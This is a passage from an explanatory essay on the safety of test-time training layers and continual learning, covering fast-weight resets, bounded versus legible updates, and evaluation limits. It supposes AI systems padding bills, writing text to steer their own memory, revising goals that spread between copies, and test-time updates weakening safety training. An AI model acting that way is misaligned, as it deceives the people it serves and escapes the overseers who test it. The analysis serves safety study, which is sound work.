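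None of this protection comes from the inner loss. An engineer could remove the reset by starting each new text with the final fast weights from the previous one, without changing the loss. There would be commercial reasons to do so. Knoche suggests that companies might pay for models that keep learning from their code, documents and messages, because at sufficient scale it makes sense to save the updates instead of recomputing them every session.

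The reset also gives less protection as texts get longer. An agent might work for weeks on what the software treats as a single text, and its fast weights would keep changing throughout. Tests on short conversations would then be weak evidence of its later behaviour.

### Bounded and legible updates

A forum post from June 2026, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes two scales for comparing systems that learn after release. Updates are bounded if something limits how far the system can drift from the version that developers tested, and unbounded if nothing does. They are legible if people can read what the system has learned, and opaque otherwise. According to the post, the risks are much more severe when updates are both unbounded and opaque. It describes both distinctions as matters of degree and notes that changes to weights can sometimes be interpretable.

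The table applies the two scales to the kinds of memory discussed so far.

| Where the system keeps what it learns | What limits its drift | How easily people can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Notes saved as text | Network weights stay fixed, and operators can delete the notes | Directly |
| Attention cache | It lasts for one text | With research tools, one position at a time |
| Fast weights in a matrix, with a reset | They last for one text | With more difficulty, because the writes merge |
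| Fast weights in a small network, with a reset | They last for one text | With still more difficulty, because each write can affect every answer |
| Fast weights without a reset | Only forgetting or a cap on their size, if the design has one | With the same difficulty, and after a longer history |

Ordinary TTT layers are thus fairly bounded but fairly opaque. Designs that let more of the network change, such as TTT-E2E, are less bounded. Hope is even less bounded because it is meant to keep what it learns and also changes how it learns.

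Forgetting can limit how large a memory grows. Suppose a running-sum memory starts at zero and erases a fraction $\alpha$ of its contents at every token, and no write is larger than $c$. The memory can then never be larger than

$$c + (1-\alpha)c + (1-\alpha)^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{\alpha}$$

If the layer erases 1% per token, the memory can't exceed 100 times the largest write. But limiting the size of the weights doesn't limit behaviour, because a small change to a memory can switch the language of every answer, and could equally switch something more important. The June post defines drift as distance from a model whose behaviour developers have tested, and no simple measure of size captures that distance.

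The best argument for a narrow inner loss is probably that it helps with one of the several ways the post says goals might change after release. A system that keeps learning on the job may be trained, in effect, to do well at that job, whatever this requires. The post compares such a system to people who bill by the hour, who can become less honest about their time. Even if the fast weights of a TTT layer with a key-value binding loss were never reset, no gradient would push them toward higher billing, because the loss measures only how well the memory matches its targets. An inner loop that learned from customers' payments would be much more worrying.

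The protection is incomplete because a memory can influence behaviour without being trained on results. Suppose an assistant reads hundreds of cases in which padding a bill went unnoticed. The inner loop stores them only as keys and values, but the frozen weights may have learned to imitate patterns in their context, so the assistant may start padding bills too. Since the layer also updates on text the model writes, a model might even write text to steer what its memory learns.

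The post's other routes to goal change depend more on persistence. A model might reflect on its goals and revise them, for example by treating several values as cases of one simpler principle. With lasting memory, the revision could outlive the conversation, and if many copies of the model share that memory, it could spread between them. A reset stops both from happening directly, although the model could still save its conclusions as text and read them later. A fixed inner loss prevents neither, because the layer processes conclusions about goals like any other tokens.

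Lasting memory would also make evaluation harder. The post warns that developers may be unable to reproduce months of accumulated experience before release, especially the chains of cause and effect within it. If a layer resets, an evaluator can recreate its memory by running the same text through the network again. Without resets, the evaluator would need everything the system had read since release, in order.

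Filtering dangerous material out of the training data also becomes less useful, because a system can learn after release what its developers left out. According to the post, someone could also feed it the material piece by piece, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset. A fixed loss doesn't prevent this, because the layer stores dangerous facts by the same rule as harmless ones. Resetting the fast weights when the text ends at least removes the facts from them.

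According to the post, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to release systems with unbounded, opaque updates to the public, particularly if readable alternatives are good enough for most jobs. But it expects such systems to appear as open-source models once continual learning is widespread, and a large gap in ability could push companies to follow. Byrnes raises a similar problem for inspection. If a system keeps changing as it runs, a careful company has to keep pausing it to recheck it, and may lose to a competitor that doesn't.

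*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (2026) reports that updating a model's weights at test time can weaken its safety training. The experiments adapted ordinary open-weight language models, not networks built with TTT layers, and those models had learned to behave safely with weights that stay fixed during use. Developers of a TTT network can keep the inner loop running during safety training, so that the outer loop learns to produce safe answers while the network's memory changes. They would still need to test whether the answers stay safe after texts much longer than any used in that training.
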